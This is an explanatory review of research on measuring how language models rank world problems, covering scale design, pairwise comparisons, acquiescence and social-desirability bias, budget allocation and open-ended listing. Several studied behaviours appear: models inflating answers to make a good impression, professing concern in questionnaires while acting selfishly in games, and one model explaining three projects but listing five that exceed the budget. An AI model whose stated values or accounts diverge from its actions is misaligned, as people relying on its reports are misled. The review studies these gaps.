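A scale's length and labels also affect the answers. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The models were recent, but most were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

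Jo and colleagues used 16 scales that varied in three ways. A scale allowed decimals or only whole numbers, had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and either ran from a negative number to a positive one or had no negative numbers. They converted every score to a position between 0 (the bottom of the scale) and 1 (the top), then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one way.

Changing one feature of the scale moved the average score by about 0.10, a tenth of the scale's length. It also moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale. A detailed scoring guide made almost no difference.

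Toxicity was the least stable of the three. Between 29% and 40% of comments changed category, depending on the feature, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. On scales that allowed decimals, models placed 47% to 52% of comments in the top third if the scale included negative numbers, but only 12% to 22% if it didn't. They seemed to treat zero as "not toxic" even when it was the middle of the scale. Importance, like toxicity, runs from none to a great deal and has no negative side, so a scale from −5 to 5 would be a poor choice for rating world problems.

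Jo and colleagues reran the three open-weight models at higher reasoning settings, which made scores only slightly more stable. Between the lowest and highest settings, the average shift in scores fell by 0.009 when the scale changed between decimals and whole numbers, by 0.006 when its length changed, and by 0.016 when negative numbers were added or removed. For Qwen3.8 27B, however, the share of texts that changed category when the scale's length changed rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

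These figures describe scores and categories, so they don't show how often two texts swapped ranks. If every text's score rose by 0.10, the ranking would stay the same. The film reviews suggest that a ranking can stay similar when the scale changes if the items differ clearly, since the rank correlation between the models' scores and human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.95 throughout. A uniform shift matters more for a cutoff such as "fund everything above 7", because it can change which problems pass.

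A finer scale can reduce ties, and researchers have used scales as fine as 0 to 1,000 when comparing popularity scores with pairwise choices. But the extra points help only if the model uses them. In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, scores clustered at the midpoint and on whole numbers.

### Differences that pairwise choices pick up

When two problems tie at 9, a researcher could ask the model to choose between them, but tests of models that judge recorded speech show a risk in doing so. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined six such models, changing one feature of a recording at a time. Most of the models both scored clips separately and chose the better of two clips, while the others did only one of these. Huo and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie as half a win.

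The most extreme case came from adding a second of silence at each end of a clip. UniSRM, a model trained to judge speech quality, gave the padded and original clips nearly the same scores. But in direct comparisons it favored the original, and the padded clip averaged 0.069, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The other models showed mixed effects or many ties, so the penalty for silence isn't general across models.

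A change in volume had a smaller but more consistent effect. When two versions of a clip differed only in volume, all five models that compared pairs preferred the one that was 6 decibels louder, with an average preference of 0.578. One of them, SQ-LLM, had given the two versions identical scores. Human listeners also preferred the louder version, at 0.612.

The result most relevant to lists of problems is that wording affected which item models preferred. Huo and colleagues had models compare spoken sentences with simpler versions that had the same meaning. The models preferred the fuller sentence by 0.707 on average, while human listeners were close to indifferent at 0.547. Length alone didn't explain this, because adding silence to the simpler clip or repeating its words didn't make the models prefer it. When the clips were scored separately, the fuller sentence had no consistent advantage.

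A pairwise comparison can therefore reveal a preference that is too small to change a rating, but that preference may be unrelated to the quality being measured. If one problem is described as "malaria" and another as "the growing burden of preventable deaths on poorly lit rural roads", the difference in description might decide the choice between two problems that would be rated equally. The evidence comes from audio models, and text models may respond differently. Still, giving all problems equally full descriptions would remove the risk with little effort.

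### Agreement bias

Many questionnaires ask people how much they agree with a statement. Some people tend to agree regardless of its content, which is called acquiescence or agreement bias. Researchers can detect this bias by pairing statements with opposite meanings, such as "Malaria is an urgent problem" and "Malaria can wait."

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this method on 56 instruction-tuned models. They wrote each answer as

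answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the view or trait the statement measures, and b is the bias. The sign k is +1 if agreement indicates more of the trait and −1 if it indicates less. Suppose a model gives 5 out of 5 to "Malaria is an urgent problem" and 3 to "Malaria can wait." Half the difference between the answers, added to the midpoint of 3, gives a view of 4. The average of the two answers is also 4, one point above the midpoint, so the bias is 1.

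On a personality questionnaire with 300 items, this kind of bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Five models gave the same number to every item. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones on average, but still more biased than the average person.

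These percentages describe differences between models, so they may not apply to how a single model orders problems. If one model adds half a point to every rating, its ratings will differ from those of another model with the same priorities. Its order of problems will stay the same, as long as all the statements point in the same direction and no rating reaches the top of the scale. Mixing statements such as "X is urgent" and "Y can wait" without reversing the scores for the second kind would distort the order.

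The direction of the bias also varies in yes-or-no questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models classification tasks based on legal texts. For the English texts, replacing a choice between two labels with a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, so the bias was towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreeing. Braun found no such consistent pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that newer models still have strong biases of this kind, some towards "yes" and others towards "no."

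### Answers that make a good impression

A model may also give the answer that sounds best. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 invented people with known personalities. The models answered a questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. They either rated 60 statements from 1 to 7 or compared the same statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair were about equally flattering.

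Nine models and five personality traits gave 45 comparisons between honest and flattering answers. All 45 shifted significantly in the flattering direction with ratings, but only four did with matched pairs. The pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the assigned personalities, though they also yielded half as many answers.

The models had instructions to impress, so this experiment shows how easily ratings shift but doesn't measure how much they shift in ordinary use. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires without such instructions. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. It was related partly to how socially desirable the statements were, and partly to whether they described inner experiences, which some models readily claim and others deny.

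Matching would be harder for world problems. A researcher could pair problems that seem equally respectable to call important, but calling a problem important may seem respectable because people have good reasons to think it is. Matching on respectability could therefore remove part of what the ranking is supposed to measure.

### Questionnaire values and the values in replies

Ratings of importance would be more useful if they predicted what a model favours when it helps someone. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested a similar link in eight open-weight models. They measured ten values, such as benevolence, power and hedonism, with a 40-item questionnaire and a 21-item version, with each item rated from 1 to 6.

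For comparison, Song and colleagues used 520 ready-made replies to 104 real questions and requests. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely such replies matched their own thinking, which let researchers link replies to values. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, then averaged the log probabilities of the replies linked to each value. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but the models didn't write their own replies.

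The two questionnaires ranked the values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the ranking based on replies were only 0.31 and 0.28. People's questionnaire scores, however, helped predict which replies matched their thinking, so the two methods can measure something in common.

The low correlation may partly reflect noise in the second measure. Replies linked to the same value were no more alike in probability than randomly grouped ones, and a reply's probability depends on its length and wording as well as the values it expresses. Adjusting for length didn't close the gap. The study therefore gives good reason not to use the ratings to predict a model's replies, but it doesn't establish that the replies reveal the model's real values.

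Song and colleagues suggest that models recognize what a questionnaire measures. When shown an item and the definition of a value or trait, models could usually tell whether the two matched. Average F1 scores were 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, for example replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who prolongs conversations. Ratings of items about the same personality trait became much less consistent. The effect on the values questionnaire was weaker and less certain.

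They also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On the original values questionnaire, the value an item measured explained 42% of the variation in ratings before instruction tuning and 61% after. On the rewritten items, it stayed at about 45%. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if tuning affected both sets equally. The question "How important is global poverty?" makes what it measures at least as obvious as the original items do, so post-training might also make a model's ratings of world problems depend more on which problem is being rated.

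Instruction tuning raised the ratings of socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding scores based on replies rose in only seven. The replies changed in similar ways across the four pairs, but different values rose or fell in them than in the questionnaire, so a study that used only ratings would have missed that change.

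## Budget allocation: what dividing a fixed sum reveals

Someone who rates malaria 9 out of 10 and homelessness 8 could sensibly give a whole budget to malaria, or most of it to homelessness. The ratings are about how important each problem is, but the budget also depends on how much good the next dollar would do. That varies with how much money each problem already receives and how quickly returns diminish.

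### One set of priorities, three budgets

Suppose a donor has $100 to divide among three problems with importance weights of 5, 3 and 2 and no funding so far. The donor wants to maximize total benefit, which is the sum of w × f(x) over the three problems, where w is a problem's weight, x is the amount it receives, and f describes the returns. When returns diminish, the best division makes the benefit of the next dollar equal for all three. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one problem to another could increase the total benefit.

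| Returns, f(x) | Benefit of the next dollar | Best division | Amounts (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, ln x | w / x | In proportion to w | 50, 30, 20 |
| Square root, √x | w / (2√x) | In proportion to w² | 66, 24, 11 |
| Linear, x | w | Everything to the highest weight | 100, 0, 0 |

Inferring priorities from a budget requires the same assumption about returns. A split of 50, 30 and 20 implies weights of 5, 3 and 2 if returns are logarithmic, but about 5, 3.9 and 3.2 if returns grow with the square root of spending.

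Existing funding can even mean that the most important problem should get the least new money. If that problem already has $60 and returns are logarithmic, the three problems should end up with totals of $80, $48 and $32, so they should receive $20, $48 and $32 of the new money. A budget can therefore differ from a rating without being a mistake.

The size of the sum also affects what a split reveals. The world spends so much on a problem like malaria that the last dollar of an extra $10,000 would do almost as much good as the first. A donor who only wants to do the most good should therefore give the whole sum to one problem. A model that splits $10,000 among five world problems must have another reason, such as fairness or caution, or it may have treated the task as a question about relative importance. A prompt that asks for a division "according to importance" encourages that interpretation.

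### Trading tokens against a cause

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated priorities from choices about who gets what. They gave three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, fifteen tests containing 220 menus of options. Each option assigns tokens to the model, another person or an environmental cause. The tests fall into four kinds:

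- Price lists: in each of ten rows, the model either keeps a sum that changes from row to row or sends 10 tokens to an environmental non-profit. If it gives up 6 tokens but not 7, it values the donation at between 6 and 7, which yields an exchange rate without asking for one directly. A second list replaces the donation with the purchase and retirement of EU emission permits. A third fixes the model's own payment at 5 tokens and varies the donation.
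- Budget lines: the model picks one point from a range of trade-offs. In the social version, it divides tokens between itself and another person, and the cost of giving changes from line to line. In the environmental version, it and another person receive equal amounts, and whatever they give up goes to the cause at a varying rate.
- Environmental allocations: the model divides 10 tokens between itself and a climate cause, or between itself and permit retirement. Other menus offer nine ready-made divisions between the model and each of three environmental causes.
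- Choices about another person: the model chooses between pairs of payments, or from nine possible payments, to itself and someone else. These choices help separate generosity from a dislike of inequality.

When no other person is involved, the value of an option is

V = (m × own tokens + g × tokens for the cause) / 10

where m is the weight on material payoffs and g the weight on the environment. Menus with another person add terms for that person's tokens and for the gap between the two payoffs. The chance of choosing option j from a menu of n options is

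P(j) = (1 − ε) × e^(βVj) / Σ e^(βVk) + ε / n

where the sum runs over all the options. The precision, β, measures how closely choices follow the values, and the lapse rate, ε, is the chance of choosing at random. With two options and no lapses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with β multiplying the gap.

Suppose the precision β is 20 and the lapse rate ε is 0.1. If two options differ in value by 0.1, the model picks the better one 84% of the time, and if they differ by 1, it does so 95% of the time. Higher precision would help only when the values are close, because lapses cause all the errors when the values differ by 1.

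The value formula is linear in tokens, like the last row of the table. In the climate allocation, the best choice is therefore to keep everything or give everything, unless m and g are equal. A model that gave 5 of its 10 tokens because it treated returns as diminishing would look indifferent or imprecise, so the estimated weights depend partly on the assumption of linearity.

Abels and colleagues combined all fifteen tests into one estimate per model, so their main results don't show whether a price list and a direct division would give similar results. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports that five models' preferences were highly consistent across two measurement methods, but it did not compare these token tests.

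The researchers compared the tests with behavior in three games. In the first, players contribute to a shared fund; in the second, they pay to reduce the risk of a collective loss; and in the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. Each game has environmental consequences, and the model is given the rule its partner follows.

In the tests, all three models valued another person's tokens about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, their choices implied almost no concern for the partner's tokens and less concern for the environment. Abels and colleagues also looked at final rounds alone, where no later decision matters, and the models still earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. Poor planning over several rounds therefore can't fully explain the difference.

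Instructions about what to value narrowed the gap but did not close it. Models instructed to give the environment no weight still had an average implied weight of 0.21 in the tests, compared with 0.03 in the games. Models instructed to care only about the environment had a weight of about 0.95 in the tests but 0.42 in the resource game. Weights and choice parameters fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the model followed its instructions perfectly.

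The tests may therefore overstate a model's concern for causes when its own payoff is at stake. A model advising someone on how to divide money among world problems doesn't face that conflict, so the gap might be smaller there. These tests can't show whether it is, because every environmental menu offers a single cause and none includes both malaria and climate change.

### Spending the whole budget

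A model can also divide money badly even when it is given the priorities. Damle and Faltings tested this in *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) using participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which local projects to fund. They gave three open-weight models from 2024 the costs and votes for 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The benchmark was an algorithm that repeatedly adds the affordable project with the most benefit to voters per dollar.

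In one case, Llama 3.1 70B chose six projects costing $137,000 out of a budget of $500,000. Its stated reason for stopping was that the next project would exceed the budget, although $363,000 remained. The algorithm spent $481,400. In another case, the model chose three projects that fit the budget in its explanation, but listed five in its answer that cost more than $815,000.

Averaged over models and prompts, the allocations gave voters 67% of the benefit that the algorithm achieved. When Damle and Faltings removed the votes and left only the projects and the voters' age, sex and education, the average was 68%. The models seem to have wasted much of the information in the votes through poor execution. Qwen2.5 72B used it better with a prompt that presented the task as an optimization problem, reaching 90% with the votes and 82% without them.

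When a model divides a budget, a problem can receive nothing because the model stopped early, not because it ranked the problem low. Researchers can catch this by checking that the amounts add up to the total and asking again when they don't. Newer models probably make fewer such errors.

### Repeating the question

Even a valid division may change when a researcher repeats the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a described traveler was to choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. Dividing a probability of 1 among airports is like dividing a budget, except that each share represents how likely the traveler is to choose an airport rather than how important it is.

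The top choices settled within a few answers. Huang and colleagues compared two top-five lists by dividing the number of airports on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.72, slightly above the 0.67 for two lists that share four of their five airports. The rest of the distribution kept changing. For trips from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B gave some probability to 19 airports in a single answer and to 32 over twenty answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave some to 29 airports in a single answer and to 100 over twenty.

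Changing the model had a much larger effect than repeating the prompt. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models had the same top destination for only 30% of the travelers. Shuffling the list of airports made a modest difference, and Chicago O'Hare stayed in the top five in all 15 orders that Huang and colleagues tried.

If budgets for world problems behave similarly, a few repeats would identify a model's top priorities but not how it ranks the problems that receive little or nothing. Item order could also have a larger effect in a budget, because early amounts limit what remains. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a 2026 study, notes that people dividing money among charity appeals on a page might give more to the first ones simply because more money is left.

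### Dividing a national budget

Searches found no study that asks models to divide a fixed sum among problems such as malaria, war and climate change and varies the order or grouping of the list. In the closest work, *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas with 72 sub-categories. They ran each prompt six times per model and compared the results with approximate shares of actual European spending.

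The models gave pensions about 15% of the budget, compared with an actual share of 40% to 45%, and housing about 9%, compared with 1% to 3%. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models follow public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent. But they didn't measure how much people discuss each area, and their prompts mentioned housing problems in both countries. The comparison also exaggerates the differences, because the actual shares the paper cites for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing account for nearly all the money, while the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment.

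Another possible explanation is the way the list groups spending, with seven sub-categories for housing but only five for pensions and older people. The second column below shows what each area would get if a model divided the money equally among all 72 sub-categories.

| Area | Even split over sub-categories | Average of the four models | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 7% | 15% | 40–45% |
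| Health | 15% | 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 10% | 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 10% | 9% | 1–3% |
| Family | 8% | 6% | 8–10% |

Housing received slightly less than its even share, so the list alone could explain its apparent over-funding. Pensions received about twice their even share, so the models did favor them, though by far less than real governments do.

The averages also hide large differences between models and between runs. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 26%, while GPT-4o gave them 8%, which is close to their share under an even split. DeepSeek's share for health ranged from 7% to 24% across six runs of the same prompt. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe the main contrast between models as concentrated versus dispersed budgets. Part of that contrast could reflect different assumptions about returns to spending, since the same priority weights can lead to either kind of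 budget.

People also tend to divide money evenly over whatever categories they see. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020) summarizes research in which employees preferred to spread retirement savings evenly over stocks, bonds and real estate when these appeared as separate categories. An even split among infectious disease, chronic disease and war gives infectious disease a third of the money. If infectious disease is instead listed as malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, an even split gives those three diseases a combined 60%.

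A direct test would give a model both versions of the list. The nearest existing experiment is in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), which concerns evidence rather than money. Wrongly splitting a group of records, with the content unchanged, increased the measured effect by 10 to 33 percentage points, while wrongly merging groups reduced it by 9 to 32 points. Since grouping can change how much weight a model gives the same material, it could plausibly affect budgets in a similar way.

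### Equal splits and round numbers

Models sometimes divide money equally even when the task calls for something else. In one problem from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), every model except GPT-4o split the money equally, although an unequal split could have met two fairness criteria that the equal split violated. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models deciding how much of 30 cents to give another person gave nothing or exactly half in all but one trial.

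Whether a model splits money equally can depend on how the options differ. In *FairFund-Bench*, 14 models divided $10,000 among requests for aid. The median model divided the money equally every time when the requests differed only in names that signaled race or gender, but only 3% of the time when they differed in the cause of the person's need. On average, people whose need had an external cause received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused it.

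Equal splits also became rare when the requests differed in situation as well as name. The median share of equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. The models may have recognized the simpler prompts as tests of bias, or they may have treated people equally because nothing relevant distinguished them. World problems differ in obvious ways, so equal splits should be less common, except perhaps on a list that includes discrimination against more than one group.

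Round numbers limit how finely a budget can separate priorities, much as a short scale limits ratings. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that 89% to 100% of the percentages in models' investment advice were multiples of 5 when the models couldn't search the web. With search, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 family. A budget in steps of 5% has only 20 units. If each of fifteen problems gets at least one unit, only five are left to distribute, so at least ten problems tie at the bottom.

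### Giving to charity

How a request describes the people in need may also affect how much a model gives. *Narrative over Numbers* (2026) tested 16 models over 51,955 trials for the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to give more to one person with a story than to a group in equal hardship described by statistics. It reports that alignment and reasoning can amplify the effect. A budget prompt that illustrated one problem with a named child and another with a death toll could therefore distort the comparison between them.

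Models have also chosen charities without dividing a fixed sum. In a fundraising experiment run by AI Digest, four AI agents discussed cost-effectiveness figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell and chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements. They later added Malaria Consortium for European donors who couldn't give to charities based in the United States, and raised $1,984 for the two. When returns are linear, as with a sum that small, the best choice is to back a single charity, so the agents' first choice is weak evidence of how important they considered the problems they passed over.

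## Open-ended listing: which problems a model names unprompted

In a comparison, a rating or a budget, the researcher supplies the problems. An open-ended question such as "What are the world's biggest problems?" has the model supply them, so only the problems it names can be ranked. If the model doesn't name malaria, it may rate malaria as less important than the problems it listed, or it may have left malaria out for reasons unrelated to importance.

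Suppose r is the chance that a problem comes up while the model composes its answer, and v is the chance that the model includes a problem that has come up. The problem then appears on a share r × v of lists. A problem with r = 0.9 and v = 0.3 appears on 27% of lists, and so does one with r = 0.3 and v = 0.9. If the prompt supplies both problems, r is 1 for each, and the shares become 30% and 90%. A model can write a list word by word without first collecting candidates, so r and v describe its answers rather than stages of its processing.

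Supplying a list also has a drawback, because the researcher decides which issues can rank first. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment after the 2008 US presidential election, in which people named the issue that had mattered most to their vote. Of those who heard five options, 58% chose the economy and only 8% gave an answer outside the five. Of those who answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% named something outside the five.

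Supplying the items can also lower an issue's rank. In KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, foreign policy came third when likely voters volunteered an issue, but seventh of nine when they rated issues from a list. Part of that drop may come from the switch to ratings, since an issue can be the top concern of a minority but only moderately important to everyone else.

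The problems people name also follow the news. The pollster Gallup noted that health care rose sharply on Americans' list of problems in 1993–94, when the Clinton administration's reform plan was getting intense attention, and fell back once the plan left the news. Still, an experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that, on balance, open answers reflect people's important concerns. A model without web search can't follow this month's news, though its training text may contain years of past news.

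### Turning lists into a ranking

Anthropologists combine many people's lists into one ranking with Smith's salience index, or S. On a list of L items, the item in place R scores (L − R + 1) / L, and an absent item scores 0. S is an item's average score across all the lists. For example, given three lists of five problems each, a problem that is first on one list, third on another and absent from the remaining one has an S of (1 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

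S also equals the share of lists that include the item multiplied by its average score on those lists. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) supply sample data with their *AnthroTools* software, in the form of invented lists of fruit from 20 people. Peach has the highest average score, 0.88, but it appears on only two lists, so its S is 0.09. Apple averages 0.76 on 15 lists, so its S is 0.57. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane say such lists capture accessibility, importance or both, so S can't separate recall from valuation either.

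The score also depends on how many items the researcher asks for. The table shows the score a problem gets from a single list, assuming the model always names problems in the same order and stops at the requested number.

| Place in the model's order | 3 items requested | 10 items requested | 50 items requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
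| Tenth | 0 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

When a model is asked for only three problems, the one it would have listed fourth scores the same as one it would never name. When it is asked for 50, the first ten get nearly equal scores, so S depends mostly on whether a problem appears at all. Searches found no study that compares the rankings models give when asked for 3, 10 and 50 world problems. A longer request might lead a model to name neglected problems, or the model might fill the extra places by splitting climate change into floods, droughts and rising seas.

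Researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same problem. If a list has malaria first and tuberculosis third, and a researcher codes both as "infectious disease", that category appears twice. The software can keep only the earliest mention to avoid counting it twice, but a broad category still has an advantage over a narrow one because more answers fall under it. Similarly, splitting a category can raise its share of a budget.

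### ChatGPT's three biggest problems

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, "What are the 3 biggest problems in the world?" They wanted to know whether its answer would change with the politics it could infer about the user. One invented user held views typical of Republican voters on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, and another held the opposite views, but neither named a party.

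The researchers gave ChatGPT these views either by typing them into the settings as custom instructions or by discussing them with ChatGPT until it saved them to its memory. A neutral version with no stated views brought the number of conditions to five, and each answer came from a new chat.

| User | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Climate and environment | Inequality | Conflict |
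| Democratic, memory | Climate and environment | Inequality and poverty | Conflict |
| Democratic, instructions | Climate change | Inequality | Authoritarianism and democratic backsliding |
| Republican, memory | Conflict | Economic inequality | Environmental degradation |
| Republican, instructions | Conflict and instability | Economic inequality and instability | Technological disruption and misinformation |

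The answers to both Republican versions listed conflict first, and the other three listed climate first. None of the users' stated views concerned either subject. The explanations also differed with the views in memory, where the answer to the Republican version described inequality as contributing to unrest and the answer to the Democratic version described it as weakening democracies.

If each of the five answers is treated as a list, climate and inequality have the same S, 0.67, although inequality never came first. Conflict has an S of 0.53, and authoritarianism and technological disruption have 0.07 each. No heading named a disease. It is unclear from the answers whether diseases didn't come up, ranked fourth, or fell outside what ChatGPT treated as a world problem.

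Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked this question only once in each condition, so chance could account for some of the changes. They also measured the overlap in distinct words between answers, from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). The Republican and Democratic answers based on memory had an overlap of 0.29. The two Republican answers, one based on memory and the other on custom instructions, overlapped less (0.24), as did the two Democratic answers (0.26). For this question, switching between memory and custom instructions, or chance, changed the wording at least as much as switching the political views did.

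The pattern is clearer across all eight questions in the study, where the neutral answers had an average overlap of 0.31 to 0.32 with the Democratic ones and 0.25 to 0.26 with the Republican ones. A list from a model with no information about the user may therefore be closer to what it would give a Democratic voter than to what it would give a Republican one.

### Which problem, whose, and when

"Biggest problems in the world" doesn't specify whether the question is about the present or the future, or whether to count problems that people will probably solve. These details can greatly affect survey answers. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four open-ended versions of the "most important problem" question, which pollsters have used since the 1930s. The table shows what people mentioned first.

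| Question asked about | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| The most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| The most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| The most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| The world's most serious future problem if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

The change from "important" to "serious" probably had little effect. In a later experiment by Yeager and colleagues, the same change lowered mentions of the economy only from 51% to 46% when the question was about the country today, and mentions of the environment stayed at 1%.

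Each of these wordings asks about something different, so no single one is correct. But if a researcher compared ChatGPT's list of world problems with a poll about the country's problems, the difference in wording alone could produce a large gap. The same could happen if a researcher compared a model's open-ended list with its ratings but changed the question as well as the format.

### Different models, similar answers

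Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give reason to doubt that asking many models is a good way to find problems that any one of them leaves out. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and sorted them into six broad categories and 17 narrower ones. Creative writing accounted for 58% of requests and brainstorming for 15%, though a request could fall into several categories.

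Jiang and colleagues used 100 of the requests in their main experiment. They tested more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. They then turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical.

Individual models repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8, even with sampling settings that encourage variety. Min-p sampling allows more randomness but excludes words that are very unlikely compared with the model's top choice. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

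Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that formed two main clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. All 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct style.

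These similarities need a baseline, because any two answers about time will have something in common. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) provides a better comparison, though for only one survey question, about how drone operators should handle personal data. Language models' answers to it had an average similarity of 0.535, against 0.347 for people's. The two studies used different embeddings, so their figures aren't comparable with each other.

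The drone survey also shows that an answer covering more themes isn't necessarily more representative. The typical model answer covered four themes and the typical human answer only one, yet people asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as models did.

Jiang and colleagues then examined how well models judge alternative answers. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or comparing each pair, and compared them with scores from language models and from the reward models used in training. The scores agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed among themselves. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a correlation usually falls when the items differ less. But a reward model that scores equally good answers differently could teach a model to favor one of them. Jiang and colleagues leave open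 whether the convergence comes from the original training text, post-training or models learning from each other's output.

### Pooling lists from several models

If models tend to name the same problems, adding more of them gives less new information than their number suggests. Suppose each model's score for a problem has the same amount of random error, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. An average over n models is then only as precise as an average over this many independent ones:

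n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9 for 25 models and 1.98 for 100, and it can't exceed 2 however many models are added. These correlations are illustrative, because the similarity between two embeddings doesn't measure correlated error. Most of the requests in *Artificial Hivemind* were also creative, and nobody has measured the equivalent correlation for lists of world problems.

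Statistical methods can hide this dependence. In *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, Major-Smith and Purzycki recommend resampling the lists many times, calculating S each time and using the variation to measure uncertainty. If a researcher pooled 50 lists from each of 25 models and resampled all 1,250 as though they were independent, the estimated uncertainty would be far too small. Resampling whole models, with all their lists, would help, but it can't reveal an error that every model shares.

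Models might also agree because a problem really is large. A researcher could check whether salience contributes by using S as the score in the regression on magnitude and mentions.

### The same question, open and closed

Searches found no study that asks models the "most important problem" question in both an open and a closed version. The closest use of that question is in *Do AIs Know What the Most Important Issue Is?* (Mellon et al., 2024), which had models sort British people's answers into categories.

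Research on other subjects gives conflicting results. *GYROval* (2026) reviews several studies of models' values and opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice survey questions became close to random once they corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural patterns grew stronger without fixed options, whereas Moore and colleagues found that models were fairly consistent between open and closed versions of questions.

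*LLM-GLOBE* (2024) measured the same cultural values with closed ratings and with longer written answers, which a panel of models scored. The ratings differed greatly between almost all the models, including those from the same country. The study treats the written answers as more valid, partly because they gave more plausible results when compared with survey scores for the United States and China. Plausibility is a weak test, since a model could have values unlike those of either country. Using a panel also makes the results depend on a second set of model judgments, which asking a model to list problems mostly avoids.

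### Finding out why a problem is missing

Models omit some answers too consistently for chance to explain. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Four widely used commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 nano, mentioned renewable energy in nearly every answer to many of the wordings but almost never mentioned alternative economic systems.

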